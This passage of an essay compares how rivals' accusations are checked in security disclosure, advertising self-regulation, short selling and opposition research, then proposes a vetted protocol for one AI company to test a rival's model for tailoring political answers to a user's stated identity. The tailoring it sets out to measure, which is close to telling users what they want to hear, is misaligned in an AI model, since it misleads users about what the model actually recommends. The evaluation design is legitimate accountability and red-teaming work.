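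Apple did not deny that the flaws existed, and it had fixed them six months earlier. The two companies disagreed about how many people the attack had reached and for how long, and outside experts could not check either by examining an iPhone. A rival can exaggerate most easily in the parts of a report that nobody else can reproduce.

### Complaints about a competitor's advertising

An American company can take a complaint about a competitor's advertisement to a federal court or to the National Advertising Division, which the nonprofit BBB National Programs runs for the industry. The Division's rules, in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry’s Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), ask quite a lot of the company that complains:

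- It must give its name. A law firm cannot file for a client it refuses to identify.
- It must pay a fee, which for an ordinary case runs from $10,000 for companies with revenue under $250 million to $48,000 for those with $5 billion or more. Partners of the organisation get a discount.
- It must supply enough of its data for an expert to evaluate, and the Division ignores anything the company will not show the advertiser.
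- It must keep the case confidential until the decision, and must not use the decision in its own advertising.

The advertiser has 15 business days to answer and can submit the final response after its competitor replies. It can withhold trade secrets from the competitor if it provides a thorough summary. A separate board hears appeals.

Companies that challenge a competitor's advertising usually win something. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 65 cases between competitors in which the Division ruled on the claims themselves. The Division fully supported the advertiser in five and recommended dropping or changing at least one claim in the other 60, or 92%. The rate is high partly because a company that has to pay $48,000 will pick a claim it expects to defeat. The burden of proof also helps the challenger. According to Food Safety Magazine,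 the advertiser has to support its claim in a Division case, whereas in court the company that sues has to show that the claim is false.

GuruNanda, which sells mouthwash and whitening strips, suffered three of the five complete defeats. It brought four cases against Procter & Gamble's Crest products and won only part of one. GuruNanda had to pay its fees and legal costs, but the Division does not fine companies for weak complaints.

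The Division cannot force companies to comply, though it can refer them to the government. Natural Products Insider's *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising* puts voluntary compliance with the Division and two related bodies at around 95%. But in January 2026 the appeal board found that T-Mobile had not followed the board's recommendations about savings claims, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations* (2026).

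Courts have more power but take much longer. The Lanham Act, a federal law, lets a business sue a competitor whose false advertising harms it. A judge can stop the advertisement and award damages, and in exceptional cases can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. In 2008 POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, sued Coca-Cola over a drink whose label emphasised pomegranate and blueberry, although those juices made up only 0.5% of the drink. The case reached the Supreme Court and then returned to a lower court, where a jury decided for Coca-Cola in 2016. By then the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces advertising law, had found that POM's own advertisements made misleading health claims.

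### AT&T's advertisement about T-Mobile

In October 2025 AT&T used the Division's decisions to attack T-Mobile. A television advertisement called T-Mobile the "most challenged for deceptive ads", according to AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), and a press release noted that the Division had asked T-Mobile to correct its marketing 16 times in four years. BBB National Programs (2025) ruled that AT&T had broken the ban on promotional use and demanded that AT&T withdraw both.

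AT&T sued, arguing that it had never signed anything binding it to the rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) reported that BBB National Programs retracted its demand in December and stopped opposing the advertisement. A T-Mobile spokesperson said AT&T had made clear that it would "bury" a small nonprofit in litigation. T-Mobile was not neutral, but the outcome is consistent with its account.

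The advertisement was also a poor measure of T-Mobile's honesty. The Division's 2025 report has 11 entries for complaints against T-Mobile, including follow-up checks, and AT&T brought eight of them. T-Mobile was "most challenged" partly because AT&T kept challenging it. The Division had also twice that September recommended that AT&T change or drop advertising claims of its own.

The dispute soon damaged the Division's other work. T-Mobile cited the lawsuit when it refused to take part in a new case that AT&T had brought about its 5G network, and BBB National Programs referred the case to the FTC. AT&T sued T-Mobile over its advertising in August 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *AT&T Sues Charter for 'Fiber-Powered Internet' Ads*). T-Mobile countersued the next month, and its lawyer argued that AT&T used "the very same tactics" it complained about (Neenan, 2026, *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False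 Ads*). Any similar arrangement between AI companies would need a signed contract and a judge who could afford to enforce it.

### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Selling a share at $50 and buying it back at $30 earns $20, minus costs, but the seller loses money if the price rises. Activist short sellers place this bet first and then publish their reasons for thinking the company is a fraud. Like opposition researchers, they don't have to give the target time to reply or get anyone's approval for the report.

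In September 2020 Hindenburg Research reported that a truck shown moving in a video by its maker, Nikola, was rolling down a hill. Hindenburg had disclosed that it was betting against Nikola. It had text messages from a former employee and had found the road where the video was filmed. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power, a defence similar to American Bridge's for its advertisement about David Perdue's votes. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, but Donald Trump pardoned him in 2025.

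Broader evidence also indicates that short sellers find real misconduct. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that American regulators later punished for misstating their accounts. Short selling of their shares rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and rose most in the worst cases. Misconduct was also discovered faster when short selling was heavier. Most of these traders published nothing, so the study shows that they were good at spotting misconduct but doesn't show that activists' reports are accurate.

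*Short and Distort* (Joshua Mitts, 2020) examines 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on American companies published from 2010 to 2017. The share price typically fell and then recovered sharply, which suggests that many of the attacks were misleading. A short seller can profit from a false story if other investors believe it for long enough. Mitts also found that some writers who had lost investors' trust started again under a new name. A declared interest is therefore more useful when readers can also look up the accuser's earlier reports.

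The law punishes false statements, but slowly and sometimes lightly. In 2014 Gregory Lemelson, a hedge-fund manager who had bet against Ligand Pharmaceuticals, said on the radio that the company's representative had agreed its leading drug was "going away". A jury found in 2021 that he had made false statements about Ligand. The judge fined him $160,000, though regulators put his fund's profit at about $1.3 million.

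Officials can also protect the accused when the accusations are true. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator banned new bets against the payments company Wirecard for two months and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported irregularities there. Wirecard collapsed the next year after admitting that €1.9 billion of its money probably did not exist.

### What opposition research lacks

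The three fields use many of the same safeguards, though none has them all:

| Safeguard | Project Zero | Advertising Division | Activist short sellers | Opposition research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence | Full technical report | Enough data for an expert | Optional | Optional |
| Time to reply before publication | 90 days | 15 business days | None | None |
| Neutral judge | None, but experts can repeat the work | The Division and an appeal board | Courts, years later | None, though reporters may check |
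| Cost of a false claim | Reputation | Fee and legal costs | Trading losses, sometimes a fine | Mostly reputation |
| Declared interest | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |

Opposition researchers reliably offer only the last of these, and when American Bridge's allies or America Rising's clients publish the research, readers may still not know who did it. Neither group has to provide full evidence, though both sometimes do, as America Rising did with its recording of Hillary Clinton.

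The missing rules would have prevented some of the mistakes. If American Bridge had called Perdue's campaign before accusing him of signing a young woman's torso, it would probably have learned about the insulin pump. A 90-day wait would be too long in an election, since a clip from September would come out after the vote, but a few hours would often be enough.

The law does little to deter inaccurate political attacks. The Division refuses complaints about political advertising, and the Lanham Act covers only commercial promotion. A politician who sues for libel has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This protects people who criticise the powerful, but it also means that people who make careless attacks are seldom held liable.

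### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI models that borrows heavily from software security. Testers would follow agreed rules and submit a standard report that lets the company reproduce the flaw. AI companies would accept reports about much more than security and promise not to punish testers who followed the rules. A central body would pass each report to every company affected by the flaw, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

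A promise of this kind is called a safe harbour. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, divided it into a promise not to sue over good-faith research and a promise not to close the researcher's account for doing it. Only outsiders need this protection, because embedded assessors already have permission to test.

A rival might not qualify, because it could use the answers to improve its own model. The 2024 paper suggested that a trusted university or nonprofit could vouch for testers. Such an organization could vouch for a rival if the rival's model builders agreed not to see the answers.

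Companies may also receive more reports than they can handle. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided to end their cash rewards for security reports after a flood of worthless ones written with AI. A fee like the advertising Division's would discourage worthless reports, but it would also discourage students and volunteers. Charging only companies that sell a competing model would mostly avoid that.

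With a political answer, unlike a security flaw, people may disagree about whether anything is wrong. Identity tailoring is easier to judge than political slant, because a tester can show that two users got opposite recommendations without deciding which was right. The company may still reply that the model is working as intended. When a software maker tells Project Zero that it will not fix something, the team publishes the report with an assessment of the maker's reply. An AI tester could do the same and let readers decide for themselves.

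Existing advertising rules might also help if a company made a public promise. If it advertised that its chatbot gives everyone the same political answers, a competitor could challenge that claim before the Division, and the company would have to support it. The Division already examines claims about AI. In 2025 it recommended that one advertiser modify a productivity claim because the study behind it had measured only how productive people felt. But the Division could not act against a company that tailored its answers without having made a public promise about them.

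### A test with 200 political questions

Suppose company A wants to check company B's model. Company A writes 200 yes-or-no political questions, such as whether the minimum wage should rise, and registers them with a university before asking any. It then asks each question in three separate conversations, twice as a union member and once as a shop owner. Comparing the two union-member answers shows how often the model changes its recommendation by chance.

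The university gets all 600 transcripts. Its staff hide the user's job and mark each answer as yes, no or unclear. Only a change between yes and no counts as a reversal, but A must also report the unclear answers, since B could otherwise improve its score by making the model's answers vaguer.

| Comparison | Reversals | Rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union member and shop owner | 30 of 200 | 15% | about 5 points |
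| Union member asked twice | 12 of 200 | 6% | about 3 points |

The margins are 95% ranges, which assume the 200 questions are a random sample of similar ones. For the first row, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 0.05.

The two rates differ by 9 points. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the university would set aside any question that reversed in both comparisons. In the worst case for A, there are no such questions, which leaves 42 that reversed in only one comparison. If the user's job made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall in either row, and a split as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen less than 1% of the time.

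A could therefore fairly publish this: "On 200 questions registered in advance, this version of B's model reversed its recommendation 15% of the time when the user's stated job changed, and 6% of the time when it did not." It could add that the job probably affected some of the answers, and that the 9-point difference has a margin of up to about 6 points. Several stronger claims would go too far:

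- *B's model tailored 30 answers.* About 12 reversals would probably have happened anyway, and A cannot tell which. It could find out by asking each of the 30 questions another 100 times as each user, which would take 6,000 more answers.
- *B's model tells users what they want to hear.* Some reversals may have gone against the user's likely opinion. A would have to register the answer it expected each user to prefer, then count how many reversals went that way.
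- *B's model tailors 15% of its political answers.* Chance accounts for part of the 15%, and A may have picked questions on which it knew the model wavered. Having the university draw 200 at random from a larger pool would help, but real users still don't talk like invented ones.
- *A's model is fairer.* A would have to put its own model through the same test and publish the result.

The 9-point difference can also understate the problem. Suppose the model recommends a higher minimum wage to union members 60% of the time and to shop owners 40% of the time. An answer to a union member would conflict with an answer to a shop owner 52% of the time, and two answers to a union member would conflict 48% of the time. The 20-point difference in advice would raise the conflict rate by only 4 points.

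Registration helps only if A cannot hide its failures. If A quietly ran ten such tests on a model that treated everyone alike, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold for a significant result. The university should therefore publish every test that A registers, including any that A abandons. B can help enforce this by searching its own records to see whether A had asked the questions before.

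The university could also repeat 40 of the questions itself, the same share that the inspectors in Gujarat rechecked. A would leave a deposit, which it would lose if it altered or left out transcripts, but not if an honest result failed to hold up. B would then have 30 days to respond, and A would have to publish the response with its findings.

To stop B from training its model on all 200 questions, A could show B only 100 of them and leave the rest with the university for a retest. But a retest with 100 questions would widen the margin of error around a 15% rate from 5 points to 7. Drawing new questions from the same pool would be better if the pool is large enough.

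The protocol also takes away much of what A hoped to gain. B could fix the fault during the 30 days and announce the improvement on the day A published. If the companies also adopted the Division's ban on promotional use, A couldn't advertise the result.

Google accepts similar limits on Project Zero, but it has other reasons to pay for the work. It relies on other companies' software, and people use its search engine and email on iPhones and Windows computers, so Google benefits when Apple and Microsoft fix flaws in their products. OpenAI would gain much less if Claude gave a union member and a shop owner the same answer.
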